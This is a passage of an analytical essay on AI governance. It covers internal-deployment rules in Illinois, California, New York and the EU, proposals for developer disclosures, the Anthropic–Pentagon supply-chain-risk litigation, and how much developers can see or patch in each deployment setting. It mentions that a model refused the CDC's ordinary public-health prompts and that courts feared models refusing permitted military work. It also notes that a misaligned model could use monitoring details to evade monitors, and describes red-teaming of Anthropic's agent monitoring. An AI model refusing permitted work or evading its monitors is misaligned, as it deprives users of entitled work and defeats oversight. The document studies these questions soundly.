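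Illinois has gone furthest on observation. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor will see unredacted versions of what the company publishes and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor will check whether the company followed its own framework and the rest of that part of the law, which is narrower than checking whether the model is safe. All of this would begin after the hypothetical laboratory had finished its six months.

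In Europe, the laboratory's position depends on how officials and courts read the AI Act. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think a company that uses AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. The act treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Giving a model tools and access to company computers would usually meet this condition. On this reading, which nobody has tested, the act covers the laboratory's model if staff in the EU use it.

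It is also unclear how much the laboratory would have to tell European regulators. The Code requires a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when a developer places it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a system used only internally, regulators would mainly receive the company's general safety framework. This conclusion conflicts somewhat with their argument that internal use can count as placing a model on the market. The laboratory's lawyers would presumably choose the interpretation that required less disclosure.

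All three state laws exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. These laws therefore cover a laboratory's own research more fully than its work for the armed forces.

### What regulators may still miss

Kwon and Casper argue that a company could comply with such laws and still leave regulators knowing little about its internal models. One difficulty is deciding when a duty begins. California and New York require a framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A model that helps build its successor is doing useful work while its developers are still improving it. The hypothetical laboratory could call the first four months testing, even if hundreds of engineers used the model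 every day for their work.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, has a larger gap. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but its main enforcement tool is a ban on deploying a model without complying. The bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would never apply to a company that kept its model to itself.

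Risk assessments can also go out of date quickly. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do far more, but the company decides which changes are important enough to disclose and may consider each one too small. Models on sale change less often, partly because customers want stable versions. The EU Code handles this better than the state laws because new tools or extra computing power can trigger a fresh assessment, but the developer still judges whether its earlier safety case holds.

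The third gap is that regulators depend on the company for information. When a developer sells a model, its users, researchers, journalists and competitors all examine it, and officials can learn from any of them. An internal model gets no such scrutiny. Under the federal bill, a company could run a very capable system for years before officials knew there was anything to request. The summaries that California and New York require help somewhat, but they contain the company's conclusions without the test results behind them.

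Some details in Kwon and Casper's January 2026 comparison of the laws need correcting. They found no independent means of verifying companies' claims in either California or New York. That is still true of California, but New York has since launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' frameworks, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports. The amended act does not require companies to give the centre unreleased models. The comparison omits Illinois's audits because the state had not yet passed its law. It also describes California's summaries as quarterly without mentioning that a developer can set another schedule.

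One proposal is to apply the law according to what a system does, for instance whether the company relies on its work or lets it reach sensitive infrastructure. Such a rule would be well targeted, but officials would have to rely on the company to tell them whether a system met the criteria. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify but might not track the danger very well. Either rule would make it harder for the laboratory in the hypothetical case to extend its "testing" period indefinitely.

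### What a company could disclose

The state laws require summaries but say little about what should go into them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions for companies to answer. Their list covers any model that does sensitive work inside a laboratory, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can buy the same model. They also acknowledge that answering has risks:

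- On capabilities, a company would explain how its internal models differ from those on sale, how they score on tests related to automating AI research, and what share of its computing power for running models they use. Competitors could learn about its research strategy from this, and might speed up their own work in response.
- On usage, it would list the tasks it gives the models, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. This could reveal proprietary methods, or provoke criticism if people review very little.
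- On safety mitigations, it would describe how it monitors the models and how hard it has tried to defeat its own monitors. An attacker or a misaligned model could use the details to evade them.
- On governance, it would say who has access, which uses it forbids, and what it plans to do if a model behaves worryingly. A company that has to publish bad findings may look less hard for them, and one with poor practices may defend them by pointing to a competitor's worse ones.

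Charnock and colleagues would deal with most of these risks by having companies publish a general account and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Companies would report after any significant change in how they use internal models, and at least every 90 days. If a company answered only a few questions, the researchers would want to know what behaviour it monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it has, and what share of the changes to its training systems human experts review. The last answer seems particularly useful because an auditor could check it against the company's records.

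The paper concedes that an outsider cannot easily verify such a report without access to the models and the systems around them, but it argues that companies have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. SB 53 partly supports this argument by prohibiting materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. However, a company risks little by making a false statement if nobody can discover that it is false.

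Outsiders cannot easily judge the quality of the summaries filed so far because California exempts them from its public records law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report, but it has to cover only critical incidents, in anonymised form. New York may pass summaries to other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would let more officials, but not the public, compare companies.

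The public has to rely on what companies release or allow evaluators to publish. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, contained the claim about its research threshold that METR disputed. Charnock and colleagues also cite Anthropic's disclosures about Claude Mythos Preview, which staff used widely during the later stages of its development. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before giving it to staff more widely, and employees reported that it made them about four times as productive on average. These figures at least let readers ask whether a day was long enough to test a model the company was about to rely on so heavily.

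METR has also published what Charnock and colleagues call the first cross-company assessment of the risks of internal deployment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so it could examine them directly, which a state official reading a summary cannot do.

### The case against further duties

AI companies have legitimate trade secrets in how they build and test their models. Kwon and Casper accept that information given to a regulator could leak to competitors through a security breach or a public records request. A government file on how a company monitors its best model would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. These are good reasons to restrict who sees the information and how they store it, but less convincing reasons to withhold it from regulators altogether, because other industries manage similar risks. American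 nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins. An equivalent for AI would be expensive because it would need secure premises and officials who understood the evidence.

The burden on research is probably a stronger objection. If the law treated every experiment as a deployment, researchers might avoid harmless work or spend their time documenting it. Charnock and colleagues want companies to report tests, some of which are difficult and expensive to run, but do not estimate how much staff time their proposal would take. They expect most of the cost to come at the start, while a company works out which internal models it has. Laboratories already must meet different deadlines in different states, and more duties could add paperwork without making any model safer.

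An opponent of further regulation could also point to OpenAI's long-running model, which the company fixed without help from any state official. New duties would be easier to justify if they focused on cases that staff are less likely to catch or fix, such as unwatched automated tests and dangers to outsiders, and did not require equal detail about every internal use.

### Evaluators in the building and the White House accord

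In September 2026 two of the companies offered to let outsiders look more closely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding independent evaluators inside AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He also called for companies to coordinate the pace of development and for international cooperation, but Anthropic committed only to embedding evaluators on its own. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

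An evaluator working inside a company could substitute for observation much better than a quarterly summary could. Charnock and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The state laws do not obstruct such work, because giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it.

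Embedded evaluators can also complain to the people who train the model, so they offer voice and transmission. But the arrangement is voluntary and lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Anthropic's redaction of the evidence that METR had found most informative shows that a company can also limit what evaluators tell everyone else. An evaluator who was refused important information could resign publicly, which would be a form of exit and might seriously damage the company's reputation. But an evaluator who hoped to keep working there would have a reason to tolerate the refusal.

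President Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026), but it has no legal force. An auditor could observe what the companies do, and a board committee would give the findings a route to people who can order changes, but the incentive to act on them would have to come from outside the accord.

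The accord's external auditor resembles the one Illinois will require from 2028, but a company that dismissed its auditor under the accord would break no law. In Illinois, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. Both sums are small for a company of this size. If it hoped to sell to the federal government, it might well lose more money by offending the president.

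## A military buyer against a developer's limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had offended the president seven months before he signed that accord with the company. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision. The government responded by labelling Anthropic a risk to national security. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts and won in one.

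The Pentagon was a wealthy, informed customer with several suppliers to choose from, which is the kind of customer the market argument relies on. It used that position to demand fewer limits on the product. The most detailed public account is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which draws on both sides' emails and sworn statements. She ruled mostly for Anthropic, but the two sides agree on most of the facts she recounts.

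### Two years of military use

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. A Pentagon agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. In July 2025 the company won its two-year contract to bring AI into work across the Pentagon.

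Military users already had looser terms than ordinary customers. The safeguards on commercial Claude can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity, but the monitoring on Claude Gov could only record risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. The military usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these prohibitions were only contractual because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

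Anthropic had also responded to at least one complaint from a government customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Market discipline worked normally in this case. The government later cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC was unhappy with the fix.

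### The "any lawful use" clause

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

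Such a clause overrides the developer's usage policy but does not change the model's weights. A model that tends to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them after both sides sign, unless someone retrains it.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the clause general policy. In his memorandum on AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

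Between December and early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI made possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said Anthropic based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, and was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

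Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" on these uses and gave an interview to the *New York Times* in February. Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

### The deadline and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production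 Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Civilian agencies began removing Claude almost at once. A little over an hour after the president's post, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering customers' emails.

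Michael completed a four-page memorandum on the risk afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. Anthropic received notice of them on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

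### Why the two courts differed

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes for its designations, as Mayer Brown (2026) explains, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. It challenged the one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in the federal court in San Francisco, along with the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The other designation came under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. According to Lawfare, a company excluded under that law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

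Section 3252 applies to the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. In her ruling of 27 August, Judge Lin read this as a law against covert attacks and hacks. Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms, and she found no reason to believe it would turn to sabotage.

Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon had deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new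 model and that the Pentagon decides when to deploy it.

In Lin's view, Anthropic stood out only because it had asked questions and criticised the department in public. She held that the government had retaliated against speech protected by the First Amendment and had punished the company without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Congress was supposed to receive an explanation of the milder measures he had considered, but his letters contained none. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) report that Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic and set the designation aside. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

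The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The ruling differs from Lin's mostly for three reasons.

One difference is in the wording of the laws. The 2018 law covers what "any person" might do, while § 3252 refers to an adversary. The 2018 law also covers manipulating a product as well as sabotaging it. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

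The judges also differed on how much Claude's training mattered. Lin focused on whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the Pentagon was already running. The majority noted Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. On this view, even a signed "any lawful use" clause would not have removed the risk, because a refusal could remain in the model's weights.

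The third difference is how far each court deferred to the defence secretary. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. Lin also accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she was reviewing much broader measures, including the order to contractors, which the government conceded had no statutory basis.

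The two rulings are still hard to reconcile. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the San Francisco case, yet it rejected Anthropic's claims about free speech and due process. It presumably thought the narrower designation had a sufficient basis apart from the company's public statements.

Henderson read the 2018 law more narrowly. In her view, it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a risk. That contradicts her own words, so the summary probably omits a "not".

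The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows the Pentagon to continue removing Claude and to forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but it does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked for a rehearing en banc, which means before the full appeals court instead of a three-judge panel. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

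### The case for the Pentagon

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the laws on surveillance and the use of force, but neither can remove the chief executive of an AI company. If each supplier could add its own rules to the law, the limits on the armed forces would depend partly on whose software they had bought.

Commanders also need to know in advance what their tools will do. Michael said in a statement to the court that Anthropic's leaders had offered, at a meeting on 4 December, to consider exceptions to one of their limits, but that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer might reasonably object to waiting for a vendor's answer during an attack. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation while speaking to another military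 supplier. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nobody has identified any step the company took to stop it.

Refusals that come from a model's training are a more serious problem for a military buyer because nobody can find them all by inspecting the weights. The CDC ran into such refusals in ordinary public health work, and a model trained mainly for civilians might be much more likely to refuse a battlefield request. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude might remain unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's later opinion on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations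 to fail.

The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports. Its insistence on the clause is consistent with that, since a buyer can object to giving a supplier control over a decision without wanting to decide it differently. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

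These are good reasons to buy from another supplier, but weaker reasons for what the government did. Every supplier's models are opaque, so all of them need careful testing. A few days before Hegseth declared Anthropic a danger to national defence, he had considered declaring Claude essential to it. If Michael believed his own memorandum, it is hard to see why he was close to signing a new contract with Anthropic two days later.

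### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, and it believed that the model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Its position was similar to that of a crane manufacturer, who may know that a crane becomes unstable above a certain load. The buyer owns the crane and may have an excellent reason to lift something heavier, but the crane would still be unstable. With autonomous weapons, the people harmed by an error would also not be the ones who had accepted the risk.

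The Pentagon could reply that it has its own experts and tests models on military tasks that Anthropic never sees. It might reasonably conclude that Claude performed better in some setting than Anthropic expected. But Anthropic had seen how its models behaved across a far wider range of uses, and a buyer's tests can miss rare failures, so each side had evidence the other lacked.

Anthropic's limit on surveillance rests on two arguments. The first is that Claude might gather more than its user asked for, a reliability problem that better training might fix. The second is political, that the law has fallen behind the technology. A rule written when analysts had to read records one by one may permit something very different once a model can read all of them, and a more accurate model would make this concern more serious. Amodei presented the second argument partly as a matter of conscience.

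Companies often turn down lawful work for moral reasons, and Anthropic did not try to stop the Pentagon from buying elsewhere, though critics can fairly object that a company with a political concern should take it to Congress. Anthropic's two restrictions were in force the whole time that the department cleared the company for secret work and, according to Anthropic, gave it only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

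A refusal to sell comes closer to a veto the harder the supplier is to replace. If several other models can do the job, the buyer loses some time and money. If one company's model is far better than the rest, that company's terms can influence what a government is able to do, even though it has only declined a sale. Hegseth said that he had plenty of other vendors, which suggests that Anthropic was replaceable, but he also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply him, which suggests that it was not. The concern about private power would grow if one developer pulled well ahead.

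### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. According to a leaked memo that *The Information* published, Amodei told his staff the same day that the agreement's "safety layer" was "safety theater". OpenAI had just gained from Anthropic's loss, so his description is not good evidence of what the layer does. Judge Lin mentions that OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed to the layer, but does not describe it. If the layer works, the Pentagon was willing to accept some protections from a supplier that did not claim a right to forbid lawful uses.

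Hegseth's January memorandum also applies to Google, OpenAI and xAI, so any new contract they sign for AI services should contain the "any lawful use" clause. A supplier could accept the clause and still train its model to decline some requests, or filter what reaches the model if it runs the service on its own computers. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning makes those measures riskier for the supplier, because the majority treated restrictions built into Claude as evidence against Anthropic.

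Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it, according to the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In the San Francisco case, 38 people who work at major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the catastrophic misuse of AI. Their support shows that a developer's staff may favour limits that its customer dislikes, but not that they could persuade their own employers to give up a Pentagon contract.

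### Competition for a buyer that wants fewer limits

The case meets the market argument's conditions better than most government purchases do. The Pentagon noticed the restrictions, complained about them to Anthropic's chief executive and could buy from another supplier. Anthropic had a strong financial reason to give in, and it dropped most of its original restrictions. The buyer's pressure changed the developer's behaviour, as economists would expect, but it led the developer to permit more.

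More competition would probably not have changed the direction of that pressure. More suppliers help a buyer get what it wants, and here the buyer wanted a supplier that would leave decisions about use to the government. An American whose messages an agency collects by mistake, or a civilian whom an autonomous weapon mistakes for a soldier, is not the customer and cannot switch to another model. Their protection has to come from law, from the military's own rules or from a developer willing to lose the sale.

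The Pentagon also had powers that no ordinary customer has. It could have ended its contract and bought from someone else, which Hirschman calls exit, and Lin said it was entitled to do so. The commentary in Notice & Comment contrasts that ordinary route with the rarely used statute the department chose. Hegseth's order to contractors went further by trying to make thousands of other businesses leave Anthropic too. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and that the intended audience was presumably other AI companies and defence contractors. A developer negotiating with the Pentagon today has to consider the risk of losing private customers as well as the contract.

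### What a military buyer means by reliable

The Pentagon does reward models that work. Before the department approves a new version of Claude, it and outside cloud companies test the model with prompts that imitate real military tasks and compare its behaviour with set standards and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to the department's feedback. A model that invented the contents of intelligence reports would presumably do badly in these tests, and the developer would learn of the problem.

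The government remained interested in Anthropic's models despite the dispute. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying the model. If those reports are right, part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic wanted its best product within about six weeks. A developer with a strong enough model can evidently keep some government customers while refusing others' terms.

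But "reliable" had two meanings in this dispute. Hegseth and Katsas were mostly concerned with whether a model would carry out an authorised task, while Anthropic was concerned with whether it would do so correctly. A targeting system that always produces a target when asked is reliable in the first sense, but it may be dangerously prone to picking the wrong target.

Pressure from military customers would probably remove refusals from a model faster than it removed confident mistakes. Users notice a refusal at once and have an immediate reason to complain. A wrong identification can look exactly like a right one, and on a battlefield there may be no way to find out later, as Sullivan argues about military AI in general. This prediction is an inference about incentives, since nobody has published a comparison of how military feedback changed a model over time.

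The armed forces do have their own reasons to look for the second kind of fault. Misdirected weapons kill friendly soldiers, waste ammunition and can turn allies against a war. The military says "humans make final calls", according to the headline of Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). If officers examine each recommendation, they may catch many errors that a fully autonomous system would act on. That protection depends on how much time they have and how often they overrule the machine, and the contract clause doesn't guarantee either.

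### Whether other customers rewarded the refusal

Anthropic lost some business after the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched from Claude to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about being associated with it. Law firms advised military contractors to reconsider their relationship with the company, and many of those contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude. Trade associations told the court that their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Anthropic's models.

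Anthropic estimated that, if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. Military Times reports that the company says the designation has already cost it billions. These figures come from Anthropic, a party to the litigation, and a court order suspended many of the measures from 26 March, so the actual loss is uncertain.

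These customers were responding to a threat from the government, and were not necessarily punishing Anthropic for its position on weapons or surveillance. A company that agreed with Anthropic would have had the same reason to leave if it depended on military contracts.

The government argued that Anthropic had suffered little, citing reports from April and June that its revenue and valuation had grown. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her order had by then blocked many of the measures. The growth shows that a public fight with the Pentagon did not drive customers away in large numbers once they could stay without breaking a government order. It is weaker evidence that they valued the refusal, because Claude was also improving quickly during those months, and a business that bought it to write software may have had no opinion about autonomous weapons. Separating the two effects would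 require knowing why customers joined or left, and neither side gave the court a survey of them.

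## Models running where the developer cannot see them

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the company could neither monitor the model nor access it. Shutting the developer out reduces the risk of sabotage, but it also keeps the developer from finding and repairing faults, because both interference and repair depend on the same logs and remote access.

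### How Claude Gov runs

In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the main technical facts about Claude Gov as undisputed. After Anthropic supplies a model to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors, it has no further part in the deployment. It cannot alter the model or shut it down, and it cannot see prompts (the requests and documents that users give the model) or the risk scores that a safeguard records for them.

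The deployed model is static, meaning its weights do not change as people use it. Anthropic cannot patch it and has to train a new model, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon test before it replaces the old one. This suits the Pentagon in one respect, because the model it uses remains the one that passed its tests. But any fault the tests missed also remains until a new model replaces the current one.

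Most of these facts come from a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business. In the San Francisco case, the government relied on his description of the testing for its own argument. But in the D.C. Circuit, Emil Michael claimed that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery. Anthropic denied this in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), saying it had "no back door or remote kill switch". Any Anthropic engineer with a security clearance would get access only from the Pentagon and would work under its supervision.

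### What happens to a fault

Suppose an intelligence analyst asks Claude Gov to summarise 40 reports about a smuggling network. Two men in the reports share a surname, and the summary mistakenly places one at a meeting that the other attended.

If she does not check the summary against the originals, the mistake goes into her report and nobody has anything to complain about. The safeguard's risk score probably won't help, because it is based on the prompt and hers was an ordinary request.

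If she does notice, she may correct the summary and carry on, since the correction takes two minutes and she has a deadline. She may instead tell the office that runs the platform. If that office has kept the session, it can reproduce the failure, but it cannot forward secret reports to Anthropic. Someone has to write a description that reveals nothing secret, such as "the model sometimes confuses people with similar names", and someone with authority has to approve sending it.

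Anthropic's engineers then have one sentence to work from, whereas the engineers in the case of the deleted project folder had the full session log. Anthropic's engineers can invent 40 reports about people with similar names and see whether the model confuses the people. If it does, they can train a later model to avoid the mistake, and the analyst will benefit once the Pentagon has tested and installed that model. If it does not, they cannot tell whether the fault depends on the length of the reports, the spelling of foreign names or something else in the originals. They also cannot search other sessions to see whether the mistake happened once or 400 times, which would normally help them decide how urgent the repair is.

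Anthropic might still learn of the fault from civilian users. Lawyers who use the commercial version of Claude to summarise witness statements may run into the same confusion and complain. Anthropic can then correct it in its next models, including those it builds for the government. Civilian complaints would not reveal a fault that appears only with the format of a classified report.

### What the developer can log, patch and withdraw

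Most deployments leave the developer more access than Claude Gov does. They range from consumer apps such as ChatGPT to weights that anyone can download. Many businesses use an application programming interface (API), which connects their software to a model on the developer's servers. Some negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts or answers after replying. Other businesses install a model on machines in their own buildings (on premises).

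| Setting | What the developer can log | What it can patch | Whether it can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Whole conversations, within the user's privacy settings | The model and its safeguards, at any time | Yes |
| Business interface (API) | Prompts and answers, often for a limited period | The model and its own safeguards, but not the customer's software | Yes |
| Zero-data-retention contract | Volume of use and perhaps the results of automatic checks, but no stored text | The same as for a business interface | Yes |
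| Third-party cloud | Only what the cloud company shares | The model, by supplying a new version to the cloud company | Usually only through the cloud company |
| On-premises installation with a link to the developer | The state of the system, but not the prompts | The software, through the link or a visit | Yes, if the model needs the link to run |
| Air-gapped system | Nothing directly | Only what the customer agrees to carry in | No |
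| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Nothing, though it can publish a new version | No |

A developer that cannot see a model may still be able to stop it. Google sells a version of its Gemini models that runs on the customer's own hardware. According to Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, all of the customer's data stays on its premises, while Google supplies and manages the software. Google therefore cannot see the prompts, but the machine must keep a constant internet connection so that Google can check that nobody has tampered with the software. Google says that if the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines that run the model shut down until it returns.

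According to Google, the same virtual machines protect both the customer's prompts and documents and Google's weights while the model is running, so neither side has to trust the other with its confidential material.

Google's air-gapped product needs no connection. According to Google, the customer downloads the software elsewhere, carries it in on an external drive and checks that the files have not changed on the way. Google warns that its online support interface may not work with this product and tells customers to consult their account manager. Repairs come as "hotfixes", small releases that the customer downloads and loads itself. One recent hotfix made these transfers smaller by letting customers load only the parts that had changed. Google can publish a correction quickly, but the customer decides when to install it, and Google will not know that a correction is needed unless somebody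 tells it.

When a model runs in a third-party cloud, the cloud company may see faults that the developer cannot. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service. Microsoft states that OpenAI has no access to customers' prompts or the models' answers and does not use them to improve its models. Microsoft does its own checks for abuse. Its software looks for suspicious patterns, AI models review a sample of what it flags, and authorised Microsoft employees may read some of it. These checks are meant to catch customers who misuse a model, so they are unlikely to detect when a model serves an honest customer badly.

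Some customers get Microsoft's approval for "modified abuse monitoring", which comes close to zero data retention. Microsoft then stores no text for people to review, although software may still examine prompts and answers as they pass through. If the software finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit or cut off the customer's access, and it may ask the customer to accept human review again. Because Microsoft has no record of what the model wrote, a customer who wants to complain about a bad answer needs to have kept a copy.

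Microsoft says that some of its abuse monitoring features are turned off in its cloud for American public bodies, and that customers there are responsible for their own measures. By April 2025, American authorities had also approved OpenAI's models for Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds (Microsoft, 2025).

A developer has the least control over a model when users have downloaded its weights. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and people can run them without an account or any contact with the company. If OpenAI found a serious fault, it could warn users and release a better version, but it could not make anyone replace the old one.

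### Why customers shut the developer out

An intelligence agency's questions can be as sensitive as the answers. Anyone who reads its request for everything known about a particular harbour learns that the agency is interested in it. Ordinary organisations also have secrets, some of which belong to other people. A hospital that keeps patient records off a developer's servers is protecting its patients, who might object strongly if engineers read their files to improve a product.

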